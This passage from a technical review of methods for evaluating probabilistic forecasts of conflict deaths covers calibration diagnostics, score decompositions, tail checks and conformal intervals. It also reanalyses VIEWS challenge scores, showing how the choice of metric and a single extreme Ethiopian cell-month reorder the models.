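A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability, so a calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal. Evaluators can draw one for each death toll that matters to users, such as at least 1, 25 and 1,000 deaths, because different thresholds can reveal different errors. In the running example, a forecaster who predicts a 1% chance of 10 deaths is calibrated for at least 1 death, but she gives zero probability to at least 25 and at least 1,000 deaths, each of which happens 1% of the time.

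*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that estimates the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country and at least one in a grid cell. The paper describes these probabilities as calibrated and derives them from a negative binomial distribution with extra zeros. Even a suitable distribution can have the wrong parameters for the months ahead, and a reliability diagram would show this.

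Evaluators usually divide the forecasts into bins and compute how often the event occurred in each, but the results can be unstable. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 bins gave drastically different reliability diagrams. The software guide *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* notes that bins with equal numbers of forecasts can also give unstable results.

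Dimitriadis and colleagues replace the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast probability rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast probability and starts with each case as its own group, with an outcome of 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a higher average outcome than the next group, the algorithm merges the two.

| Forecast probability | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
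|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths occurred (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Here the algorithm merges the third, fourth and fifth cases because the outcome of 1 comes before two zeros. The data determine the bins, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them. In Niamey, the algorithm gave a frequency of 12.5% for all ensemble forecasts between about 17% and 38%.

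With so few cases, the recalibrated probabilities mostly reflect chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands, which show how far the curve would depart from the diagonal if the forecasts were calibrated. For small and medium samples, they repeatedly simulate outcomes from the forecast probabilities and mark the range that contains 90% of the resulting curves.

The bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases, so they will usually be too narrow for conflict data. Calibration is also harder to check when events are rare. Suppose a model gives 2,000 country-months a year a 0.1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths. Over six years, the expected number of such months is 12. Even if the months were independent, any number from 6 to 19 would be consistent with calibration at the 95% level, a range of frequencies from 0.05% to 0.16%. The scale of the diagram matters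 too, because on ordinary axes an always-zero forecast for an event with a 1% frequency looks almost the same as a perfect one.

### Splitting a score into three parts

The recalibrated probabilities also allow evaluators to separate calibration from the ability to tell dangerous places from safe ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute three average scores: $S$ for the original forecast, $S_C$ for the recalibrated one, and $S_R$ for a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. Then

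$$S = \underbrace{(S - S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(S_R - S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the evaluator corrected the probabilities. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecast scores than the constant one. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the task, which is the same for every forecaster. If the evaluator uses isotonic regression to correct the probabilities, miscalibration and discrimination are never negative under any proper score.

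The table shows the split of the long-run Brier score for "any deaths" in the world where 90% of countries have a 5% risk and 10% have an 85% risk.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 85% (true) | 0.0555 | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.1131 |
| 8% and 58% | 0.0636 | 0.0081 | 0.0576 | 0.1131 |
| 13% everywhere | 0.1131 | 0 | 0 | 0.1131 |
| Always zero | 0.1300 | 0.0169 | 0 | 0.1131 |

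The forecaster who reports 8% and 58% has the right overall frequency and ranks countries perfectly, but she is too cautious about those at war. The evaluator could correct her probabilities and get the best possible score. This wouldn't work for the constant forecast of 13%, because it gives every country the same probability.

In Niamey, the raw ensemble forecast from the European weather centre had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Miscalibration added 0.066 to its score, and discrimination lowered it by only 0.044. The forecast still discriminated better than two rival methods, so a forecaster who looked only at the total score might have discarded a model that needed recalibration.

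Because the Brier score hardly penalises forecasts that understate the risk of rare events, evaluators who care about warnings should decompose the log score as well, provided that no forecast gave zero probability to something that happened. They can also decompose the CRPS by adding up the Brier components across all death-toll thresholds.

Gneiting and Resin extend the diagram and the split to quantiles. The algorithm merges groups in the same way but takes the quantile of the pooled outcomes instead of their average, and quantile loss replaces the Brier score. At level 0.95, a forecast of zero is calibrated if at most 5% of the outcomes are above zero. Always forecasting zero is therefore calibrated for grid cells, where about 1% of months have deaths, but not for countries, where 13% do. For grid cells, the diagram is useful only for the few forecasts above zero.

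Gneiting and Resin applied these tools to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Miscalibration generally rose and discrimination fell as the forecast horizon lengthened, and at horizons of four quarters or more, the forecasts did worse than a constant forecast. A single average over all horizons would have hidden this, so conflict evaluators could draw separate diagrams for three and 14 months ahead. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2024) proposes formal tests that cover several horizons and quantile levels at once.

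### Tail calibration

A forecast can pass every ordinary check that evaluators can run in practice and still be wrong about the largest tolls. Average scores can't establish that the tail is right either. Allen and colleagues therefore define calibration for outcomes above a high threshold $t$ and examine what happens as $t$ rises. They check how often outcomes exceed $t$ and by how much.

The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above $t$ with the number that the forecasts implied:

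$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \big(1-F_i(t)\big)}.$$

It should approach 1. A higher value means that the forecasts understate the chance of extreme tolls. To check severity, the evaluator takes only the outcomes above $t$ and computes the position of each within the part of its forecast above $t$:

$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}.$$

These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For counts, the evaluator again picks a random point within each jump.

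The diagnostic plot combines the two checks. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, it shows the number of outcomes above $t$ with $z_i \le u$, divided by the number of exceedances the forecasts implied. The curve should lie near the diagonal, and evaluators draw it for several thresholds to see whether it moves closer to the diagonal or farther from it.

In the earlier example, a war kills at least 500 people every month, the true tail exponent is 1.5, and the forecaster uses 1.1.

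| Threshold | True chance | Forecast chance | Occurrence ratio | Share of $z_i$ below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 47% | 0.76 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 3.2% | 7.9% | 0.40 | 61% |
| 50,000 | 0.10% | 0.63% | 0.16 | 61% |

For a correct forecast, the last two columns would be 1 and 50%. Instead, the occurrence ratio falls further below 1 as the threshold rises, and the tolls above each threshold are smaller than the forecaster expected. Both results show that her tail is too heavy. But only about three months in 100 exceed 5,000 deaths, so one war would rarely provide enough data to test the second row, let alone the third.

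Both checks are necessary. Allen and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts the right overall number of extreme outcomes but assigns the high risks to the wrong occasions. Her occurrence ratio is exactly 1, but when an extreme outcome occurs, it usually far exceeds what she considered likely for that occasion, so the values of $z_i$ cluster near 1.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day rain forecasts from 112 stations in central Europe. They compared the raw ensemble of 51 weather simulations with two statistical corrections, one based on a logistic distribution and one on a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. Of the two corrections, the logistic one scored about 1% better on CRPS, but its tails were much too light. The extreme value forecasts looked calibrated overall and in the tail.

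The formal tests were less favourable than the plots. For the extreme value forecasts, the test of severity gave p-values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, and the test of occurrence gave 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. The other methods did far worse, with p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. The tests treated the forecasts as independent, although heavy rain often falls at neighbouring stations on the same day.

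A forecast made of samples gives no probability to death tolls above its highest draw, so the severity check is undefined for thresholds above that draw. Allen and colleagues smoothed their 51 simulations into a continuous distribution, which improved calibration in the tail but seemed to worsen it overall. Evaluators of conflict forecasts with 1,000 draws can use higher thresholds than 51 draws would allow.

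The climatological forecast can pass these checks too, because it has the right tail for the world as a whole. Allen and colleagues recommend repeating the plots within groups the evaluator defines using other information. The threshold can also differ between places, so that a toll can count as extreme in Ghana but not in Ukraine.

### Conformal intervals for conflict deaths

Some forecasters use past errors to give their intervals the right coverage. In the usual form of conformal prediction, they train a model on part of the data and compute its errors on a separate calibration set. They then extend each new forecast in both directions by roughly the 90% quantile of those errors. With 99 calibration errors, they would use the 90th smallest. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval covers the outcome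 at least 90% of the time. This works for any model, but the errors must be exchangeable.

The coverage guarantee applies only to all cases together. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, extend it to separate ranges of death counts. They sort the calibration errors into bins by the observed number of deaths and compute a limit for each bin. The prediction interval includes a possible death toll if its distance from the forecast is within the limit for that toll's bin.

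For example, suppose the limit is 4 for zeros and 60 for all other tolls. If the model forecasts 3 deaths, the interval runs from 0 to 63. If it forecasts 10, the interval excludes zero, which is more than 4 away, and runs from 1 to 70. With more bins, the interval can have gaps. Forecasters can fill them, but coverage may then exceed 90%.

Randahl and colleagues tested the method on a VIEWS random forest with 64 inputs, some based on news topics. The data were country-months from 2000 to 2022. About 86.7% had no deaths from state-based conflict, and the deadliest 1% accounted for nearly three quarters of all deaths. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers randomly assigned 70% of the data to training, 20% to calibration and 10% to testing. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

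| Method | All | Zeros | Non-zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Bin-conditional, 2 bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bin-conditional, 7 bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Quantile forest | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Negative binomial | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Poisson | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Bootstrap of past errors | 90% | 100% | 29% |

The bootstrap and Poisson intervals have exactly the right overall coverage but miss about 70% of violent months. The bin-conditional intervals reach 90% coverage in both groups and, with seven bins, in every range of deaths. But they are wider than the other methods' intervals, and adding bins widens them further.

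Randahl and colleagues conclude that the standard method covers zeros too often, but correct central intervals would also cover almost all zeros. A correct central 90% interval excludes zero only where the chance of no deaths is below 5%. Deaths occur in 13.3% of country-months, so at most 14% can have a chance of deaths above 95%, and fewer than 5% of those have no deaths. Correct intervals would therefore cover at least 99% of zeros. By this standard, the quantile forest looks best, although it covers only 80% of months with 149 deaths or more.

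The bin-conditional intervals exclude zero in 10% of quiet months, which is 8.7% of all country-months. Even if they also excluded zero in every violent month, about 39% of the intervals without zero would belong to quiet months, so such an interval is not a near-certain warning of violence. The method suits users who want the interval to contain the death toll in nine out of ten violent months and can accept many false alarms.

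Bin-conditional intervals also don't show how likely each outcome is, which an agency needs to know to weigh the cost of precautions against a possible loss. In the running example, a model that always forecasts zero would get the same interval, from 0 to 10,000, whether the risk of a massacre was 1% or 50%.

The guarantee holds only if the cases within each bin are exchangeable. Randahl and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for conflict data. Their random split puts months of the same war into the training, calibration and test data, which probably makes the task easier than forecasting a new war. When they split the data by time instead, coverage was still close to 90%, though slightly too low in the tails.

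Coverage can also vary within a bin. In a simulation with skewed outcomes, standard conformal intervals covered 64% of the highest quarter of outcomes. Using two bins raised this to 80% and using four raised it to 90%, but even with six bins, coverage of the very highest values stayed well below 90%. The top bin for conflict starts at 149 deaths, so it combines moderately violent months with the worst months of a full-scale war. A separate bin for months with more than 1,000 deaths would help only if the calibration data contained enough such months to estimate that bin's limit.

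## How the choice of metric reorders real conflict models

Real conflict forecasts change rank when the metric changes, as the constructed ones do. The VIEWS benchmarks show this most clearly because their rules are simple enough to trace a change in rank to its cause, which in one case is a single month in one place.

### The benchmarks at country level

Hegre and colleagues score the challenge's five benchmarks. One always forecasts zero. The last-value benchmark uses a Poisson distribution around the last observed count, and the 12-month benchmark uses a place's last 12 counts. The neighbours benchmark uses the last 12 counts for a grid cell and the cells around it, and the 20-year benchmark draws randomly from global records.

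Mittermaier and colleagues describe the 20-year benchmark differently, as draws from each cell's own history. But they also report that no sample contains more than 1.9% non-zero draws, and a sample from the history of a cell with a long war would contain far more.

The table gives the country-level scores.

| Benchmark | CRPS 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average CRPS | Average binned log score | Average MIS |
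|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| 20-year | 23.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 | 86.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |
| Always zero | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| Last value | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |

The 12-month benchmark has the best average under all three metrics. The last-value benchmark has by far the worst CRPS and interval score, but it clearly beats the always-zero forecast on the binned log score. About 16% of country-months in these years had deaths, and the always-zero forecast receives a penalty of 9.98 bits for each one. A country at war in October is usually still at war a few months later, so the last-value benchmark avoids many of these penalties.

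The 20-year benchmark has the same average log score as the last-value benchmark, but for a different reason. It gives every country the same modest risk, so its penalty is roughly 0.2 bits in a quiet month and 6 bits in a violent one. Although it contains no information about where the wars are, it had the best CRPS of the four benchmarks in 2022. That year the 12-month benchmark scored worse than the always-zero forecast on CRPS but still came first on the other two metrics. Its 2022 forecasts were based on the months from November 2020 to October 2021, and Hegre and colleagues note that the wars in Afghanistan and Yemen de-escalated afterwards. The benchmark therefore probably predicted too many deaths there.

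### One cell in October 2022

The last-value benchmark's average CRPS is poor because of 2023. Over the other five years it averages 54.0, better than the always-zero forecast's 57.5. It beat the always-zero forecast in 2021, and new wars can't explain its 2023 score because its forecasts that year were far too high. Both facts conflict with Hegre and colleagues' claim that new wars caused its poor scores from 2021 to 2023.

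At the grid-cell level, Mittermaier and colleagues report that the last-value benchmark had an average absolute error of 9.78 and an average squared error of 1,134,237 for 2023. The average squared error cannot exceed the largest error times the average absolute error, so the largest error was at least 1,134,237 divided by 9.78, or about 116,000 deaths in one cell in one month. The whole region had only about 35,000 deaths that year, so the benchmark must have overpredicted, forecasting about 116,000 deaths or more for that cell and month.

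The benchmark repeats the same count in all 12 months. If one cell with a count of $X$ caused nearly all the squared error, then across the grid's 157,320 cell-months

$$\frac{12X^2}{157{,}320} \approx 1{,}134{,}237, \qquad X \approx 122{,}000.$$

This one cell accounts for about 9.3 of the benchmark's CRPS of 9.75.

The recorded deaths for 2022 support this explanation. The always-zero forecast's error equals UCDP's count, so its average squared error of 98,560 for that year implies that the squared counts sum to about 15.5 billion. The square of 122,000 is 14.9 billion, or 96% of that sum.

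The cell must be in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten deadliest country-months and Ukraine lies outside the grid. The tenth is Yemen in November 2021. The Ethiopian government and the Tigrayan forces signed a truce on 2 November 2022, so the benchmark used the death toll from the last full month of their war as its forecast for every month of the following year. A toll of 122,000 in one month and one cell probably includes deaths from a longer period or a wider area. Schincariol (2026) notes in *The geometry of conflict* that event locations are often vague or missing because the data come from news reports.

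At country level, the same count adds about 640 points to the last-value benchmark's CRPS for 2023. Without that count, the benchmark would have scored roughly 40 and beaten the always-zero forecast. Under the binned log score, 12 completely wrong country-months raise the year's average by only 0.05.

The 12-month benchmark was also affected. The always-zero forecast's errors for 2021 imply that one cell-month had between 87,000 and 113,000 deaths. If this happened in the same cell in November or December, the benchmark's sample for 2023 contained two enormous values. If the tolls were 113,000 and 122,000, the cell's 90% interval would extend to about 117,000 deaths, adding 8.9 to the average interval score for the grid. The benchmark's actual interval score was 8.7 worse than the always-zero forecast's, which fits this explanation well.

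### A transformer against the last 12 months

The Unito team from the University of Turin entered a transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of its input to weight most heavily. Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting Fatalities with Pre-trained Temporal Transformers* that the model beats the benchmarks on average CRPS and interval score but loses to the 12-month benchmark on the log score. Several of the paper's benchmark averages do not match the yearly scores beside them, so the averages below come from the yearly scores.

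| Year | CRPS, transformer | CRPS, 12-month | Log score, transformer | Log score, 12-month | MIS, transformer | MIS, 12-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 121 | 187 |
| 2019 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 102 | 89 |
| 2020 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 382 | 345 |
| 2021 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1,436 | 1,436 |
| 2022 | 119.0 | 124.0 | 1.34 | 0.69 | 2,285 | 2,142 |
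| 2023 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 842 | 1,043 |
| **Average** | **48.9** | **49.4** | **0.96** | **0.65** | **861** | **874** |

The transformer's average CRPS is 1% better than the benchmark's, although its score is worse in four of the six years. Without 2022, the benchmark has the better average, at 34.4 compared with the transformer's 34.9.

The transformer has the better interval score in only two years, 2018 and 2023. In 2023, the two extreme Ethiopian months would account for about 610 of the benchmark's 1,043 points. The transformer's narrow lead in the average is therefore probably due more to Ethiopia than to the general quality of its intervals.

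The transformer loses on the log score every year, even though Macis and colleagues trained it to minimise the log score of a negative binomial distribution. Quiet countries may explain this. If a country had no deaths in the last 12 months, the 12-month benchmark gives it a 100% chance of staying quiet, and scores 0.014 bits for each month without deaths. A model that instead gave such a country a 10% chance of one death would score 0.17 bits. Its CRPS would be only 0.01 deaths worse, which is negligible when the average is about 49. Overestimating the risk of deaths in peaceful countries could therefore lower a model's log-score ranking without noticeably affecting its CRPS.

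Macis and colleagues had not yet optimised the transformer when they ran this test, so a later version might do better.

*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes another entry, Randahl and Vegelius's observed Markov model, which assigns each country to a state such as peace, low-intensity conflict or war and estimates the chances of moving between states. In its developers' interim evaluation, the model did better than the benchmarks under all three metrics. This is stronger evidence than the transformer's 1% lead under one metric, because it does not depend on the choice of metric.

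### Tree-based models for grid cells

Mittermaier and colleagues built a hurdle model for grid cells. If a cell's predicted chance of any deaths is 3%, they take 30 draws from the predicted death tolls and add 970 zeros.

They trained their main model on the whole region and a "local" version separately on each of six smaller regions. A mixed version uses either the main or the local component for each step in each region, based on which combination performed best over the previous three years. The next table averages their yearly results for 2018–2023. Its last column gives the log scores that Hegre and colleagues published for the same benchmarks.

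| Forecast | Absolute error | CRPS | MIS | Log score, Mittermaier and colleagues | Log score, Hegre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.450 | 0.436 | 8.31 | 0.077 | – |
| Mixed model | 0.454 | 0.437 | 8.34 | 0.077 | – |
| Local model | 0.456 | 0.440 | 8.60 | 0.090 | – |
| Neighbours | 0.455 | 0.448 | 8.61 | 0.184 | 0.09 |
| 20-year | 0.449 | 0.449 | 8.98 | 0.108 | 0.11 |
| Always zero | 0.449 | 0.449 | 8.98 | 0.109 | 0.11 |
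| 12-month | 0.490 | 0.506 | 10.03 | 0.863 | 0.09 |
| Last value | 2.160 | 2.145 | 42.39 | 0.127 | 0.13 |

The main model ranks first under the three metrics for distributions. It beats the always-zero forecast by 3% on CRPS, 7% on the interval score and 29% on the log score. But the always-zero forecast does slightly better on absolute error. This last comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Mittermaier and colleagues reduced each distribution to its most probable value, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error. Using the median could not have helped much, though, because it would also be zero in nearly all cells.

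The last-value benchmark beats the always-zero forecast on the log score for countries but loses to it for grid cells, because fighting that continues in a country often moves from one cell to another. If a cell had ten deaths last October, the benchmark's Poisson distribution has a mean of ten and gives almost no chance of a month without deaths. The benchmark therefore receives nearly the maximum penalty of 9.98 bits for every such month in that cell.

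The choice of metric also affects how evaluators combine models. Hegre and colleagues planned to build a joint forecast that weights each entry in inverse proportion to its CRPS in the test years. If they combined only the main model and the always-zero forecast, the main model would get a weight of 51%, or 59% if they used the log score instead. Average CRPS is so similar across all reasonable models that weights based on it would hardly favour the better ones.

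### The same benchmark with two log scores

Hegre and colleagues report a log score of 0.08 for the 12-month grid benchmark for 2018, while Mittermaier and colleagues report 0.86, although both papers use the same formula and ranges.

The likely cause is that VIEWS resamples each forecast to 1,000 draws, whereas Mittermaier and colleagues apparently scored the benchmarks' original 12 and 108 draws, even though they define the score for 1,000. Without resampling, 12 zeros would score 0.82 in a month without deaths, and the neighbours benchmark's 108 zeros would score 0.13. Adding a few hundredths for the cell-months with deaths gives almost exactly the averages they report for both benchmarks.

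This small difference in the code moves the 12-month and neighbours benchmarks from the best log scores to the worst. The main model still comes first in every year when compared with the VIEWS figures, but its average lead over the best benchmark falls from 29% to about 14%.

### What a small difference in CRPS means

On average, the best of Mittermaier and colleagues' three models in each year beats the best benchmark by 0.007 deaths per cell-month, or about 1,100 deaths a year over the whole region.

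To find out whether such a small difference matters, they simulated a year of outcomes with the same share of violent cell-months as in the real data. They drew nearly perfect forecasts from Poisson distributions, each with the actual toll as its mean. They then made the forecasts worse by swapping some of those for violent cell-months with all-zero forecasts from other places. Each swap created a missed conflict in one place and a false alarm in another.

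| Simulated year | CRPS, all forecasts in the right place | CRPS, 10% in the right place | Average increase per 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.007 | 0.172 | 0.018 |
| 2023 | 0.010 | 0.252 | 0.027 |

On this scale, an advantage of 0.007 corresponds to about four percentage points of accuracy in 2018 and about three in 2023. Mittermaier and colleagues also shifted the forecasts at random by up to 50 deaths. Under the largest shifts, the same loss of accuracy changed the CRPS less than half as much, so this advantage would correspond to more than twice as many percentage points.

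The simulation makes a score easier to picture, but it relies on forecasts made with the death toll already known. It also leaves out tolls of 1,000 or more, and the real scores for 2021 and 2022 lie outside the range it produces.

Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that their improvement is real rather than random variation, but the simulation shows only how much accuracy a given difference in score represents, not how much that difference would vary if other wars had happened. Better evidence is that their best model beat the best benchmark in all six years, by between 0.004 and 0.014. That consistency is reassuring because the scores rise and fall almost exactly with the number of deaths. The last-value benchmark is an exception, with a correlation of −0.11, because its worst year came after the deadliest one.

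### Ranking the models country by country

An average over all cells depends mostly on the few places with many deaths. To give each country equal weight, Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the main model and the five benchmarks within each of 80 countries and averaged the ranks over countries and years. They then repeated this using only the countries with deaths in the given year.

| Forecast | CRPS, all countries | CRPS, with deaths | MIS, all countries | MIS, with deaths | Log score, all countries | Log score, with deaths |
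|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 3.70 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Always zero | 2.08 | 3.24 | 1.81 | 2.68 | 1.82 | 2.70 |
| Last value | 2.60 | 4.24 | 2.24 | 3.51 | 2.12 | 3.28 |
| 12-month | 2.38 | 3.55 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 5.88 | 5.75 |
| Neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 4.56 | 4.09 |
| 20-year | 4.85 | 3.91 | 1.81 | 2.68 | 3.55 | 3.14 |

Across all countries, the main model ranks fifth on CRPS and third on both the log score and the interval score, though the paper's text lists it as fourth on the interval score. Among countries with deaths, it ranks first on all three metrics.

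The model ranks low overall because roughly half the countries have no deaths in a given year. In a quiet country, most benchmarks forecast zero with certainty and tie for first place. The main model always assigns a small probability to violence, so it ranks behind them. For example, if five of its 1,000 draws for a cell are ten deaths, the rest are zero, and nobody dies, its CRPS is only 0.00025, but it still ranks behind every benchmark that forecast zero with certainty.

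Ranking forecasts therefore creates a bad incentive even when the underlying score is proper. In the running example, where there is a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, the truthful forecaster has a worse CRPS than the always-zero forecast in 99 months out of 100. Her expected CRPS is better, but if an evaluator ranks the two each month, her average rank is 1.99 and the always-zero forecast's is 1.01.

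The log-score ranks have a different problem. The 12-month benchmark nearly always ranks last of the six forecasts, as expected when its draws aren't resampled. If it were resampled to 1,000 draws, it would usually tie with the neighbours benchmark for first place in quiet countries, and the main model would probably fall below third overall.

Leaving out the peaceful countries removes the penalty for small risks, but it also selects cases by their outcome, which creates the forecaster's dilemma. A model that exaggerated the risk everywhere would face no penalty for false alarms in countries that stayed peaceful. The problem is less severe here than if the researchers had scored only violent cell-months, because most cells in a country at war are quiet in most months, and false alarms there still count. The main model also has the best average over all cells under the three main metrics,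 so exaggeration probably doesn't explain its success. Grouping countries by the previous year's deaths would have avoided the problem.

Mittermaier and colleagues interpret the restricted ranking as evidence that their model's gains come from places where violence occurred. Any gains over the always-zero forecast must come from cases with deaths, because that forecast gets a perfect score whenever nobody dies. The comparison with the neighbours benchmark is more informative, because that benchmark also forecasts violence in places with recent fighting. The main model's average rank on CRPS is 2.43 in countries with deaths, against 2.83 for the neighbours benchmark.

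### Larger areas can change the result

Two models can also look much closer or further apart when evaluators add up deaths over larger areas. If a model predicts 1,000 deaths in one cell and they occur in the next, squared error penalizes both the false alarm and the missed deaths, although the forecast was only about 55 km off. Schincariol therefore compared single-number forecasts from his ShapeFinder model and the VIEWS ensemble both by cell and by conflict zone, a group of nearby cells with recent violence. ShapeFinder searches the historical record for similar patterns of violence across space and time and bases its forecasts on what followed them. The comparison covered four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023.

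| What Schincariol compared | Average log ratio of errors, VIEWS to ShapeFinder |
|---|---|
| Squared error per cell | 0.05 |
| Absolute error in total deaths per zone | 0.708 |
| Distance between predicted and observed patterns per zone | 0.120 |

A positive number means ShapeFinder did better. If the logarithms are natural, the VIEWS error is typically about 5% larger than ShapeFinder's per cell and about twice as large per zone. The last row uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the predicted deaths would have to move in space and time to match the observed ones.

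ShapeFinder improves on VIEWS mainly in zones where VIEWS predicted too many deaths. Where deaths rose to more than three times their previous level, both models predicted too few, and neither had a clear advantage. An agency that mainly wants escalation warnings would therefore benefit less from ShapeFinder than the zone averages suggest. The comparison may also favour ShapeFinder because Schincariol tuned it for six-month forecasts, while the VIEWS team optimised the ensemble for 36 months.

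ShapeFinder cannot forecast the roughly 10% of deaths that occur outside zones with recent fighting. Schincariol observes that predicting zero outside these zones is still the best strategy under the usual error metrics, because the reward for predicting a new conflict is too small for the risk of error. He suggests evaluating models on their errors within active zones and, elsewhere, on a separate metric that strongly rewards correct warnings of new conflicts. That metric would have to be proper, or it would encourage false alarms.

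### Results for the true future

PRIO (2024) announced that the VIEWS team would publish new evaluations for the true-future period (July 2024 to June 2025) every month from August 2024, as UCDP released its records.

In February 2025, PRIO reported that the 12-month benchmark was leading for both countries and grid cells. Randahl and Vegelius's observed Markov model and Brandt's Bayesian negative binomial model were close behind at country level, and the models of Mittermaier and colleagues came next for grid cells.

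About halfway through the period, a forecast that repeats the last year's counts was ahead of every submitted model. Hegre and colleagues added this benchmark after the challenge began, on the scoring committee's advice, and do not use it to judge the entries. They credit Drauz and Becker with using the same idea from the start. That team's entry takes quantiles of each country's past counts and varies which past counts it uses by country and forecast horizon.

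By March 2026, Mittermaier and colleagues had reported that their models ranked first among all contributions for grid cells. The contributions are the teams' entries, so the 12-month benchmark may still have been ahead. Neither they nor PRIO give scores or separate ranks for each metric, so it is unclear whether the true-future ranking depends on the metric as much as the test-year ranking does.

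Hegre and colleagues planned a full evaluation of both periods in a second article, due in autumn 2025. The scoring committee was to judge the entries mainly by their scores, but could also reward innovation or replicability. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, records that the challenge ended with a closing event in 2025. It lists a dashboard, a leaderboard, papers on the models and one joint article, which introduced the challenge. It mentions neither the second article nor the committee's verdict, so the organisers had apparently not published either by February 2026.

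## How much evidence it takes to separate two models

The leading forecasts in the VIEWS challenge have very similar average scores, and a different set of wars might have reversed their order. An average score only estimates how well a model would do in the long run. Its margin of error is often larger than the gap between two models, and errors in the recorded death tolls increase that margin.

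### Testing a difference in scores

Economists usually compare two forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's in each month and averages the $n$ differences. If $\bar d$ is that average, the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots).$$

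Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the monthly differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ months apart, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimate of $\sigma^2$. If the models are equally good in the long run, the statistic should fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

According to Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, a test of the average score difference between two models requires the differences to have a finite variance and a stable distribution over time, and the dependence between distant months must fade quickly enough. A conflict model's advantage may not be stable, because it depends on which wars are under way. According to Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, a changing average difference inflates the variance estimate, so the test can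 miss real differences.

A simple version of the test treats each year as one observation. The table shows the results of applying it to the yearly CRPS of the main grid-cell model of Mittermaier and colleagues. With only six observations, the statistic must exceed 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Model's average advantage | Standard error | Statistic | p-value | Advantage with any one year left out |
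|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.013 | 0.001 | 11.9 | Below 0.001 | 0.012 to 0.014 |
| Neighbours | 0.012 | 0.005 | 2.3 | 0.07 | 0.007 to 0.013 |
| 12-month | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.022 to 0.082 |
| Last value | 1.709 | 1.566 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 2.04 |

The model beat all four benchmarks in every year, but only its small advantage over the always-zero forecast is clearly significant. Its advantage over the last-value benchmark is over 100 times as large, but 93% of it comes from 2023. When one difference is huge and the others are close to zero, the average and its standard error are both roughly the huge value divided by $n$, so the test statistic, which is their ratio, is about 1 however large that value is.

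The first result depends on pairing the scores by year. The always-zero forecast's average score has a standard error of 0.19 on its own, which would make an advantage of 0.013 undetectable.

At country level, the Turin team's transformer beat the 12-month benchmark by 0.4 points on average, with a standard error of 1.1. If future years varied as much as these six, an advantage of that size would need about 160 years of forecasts to reach twice its standard error.

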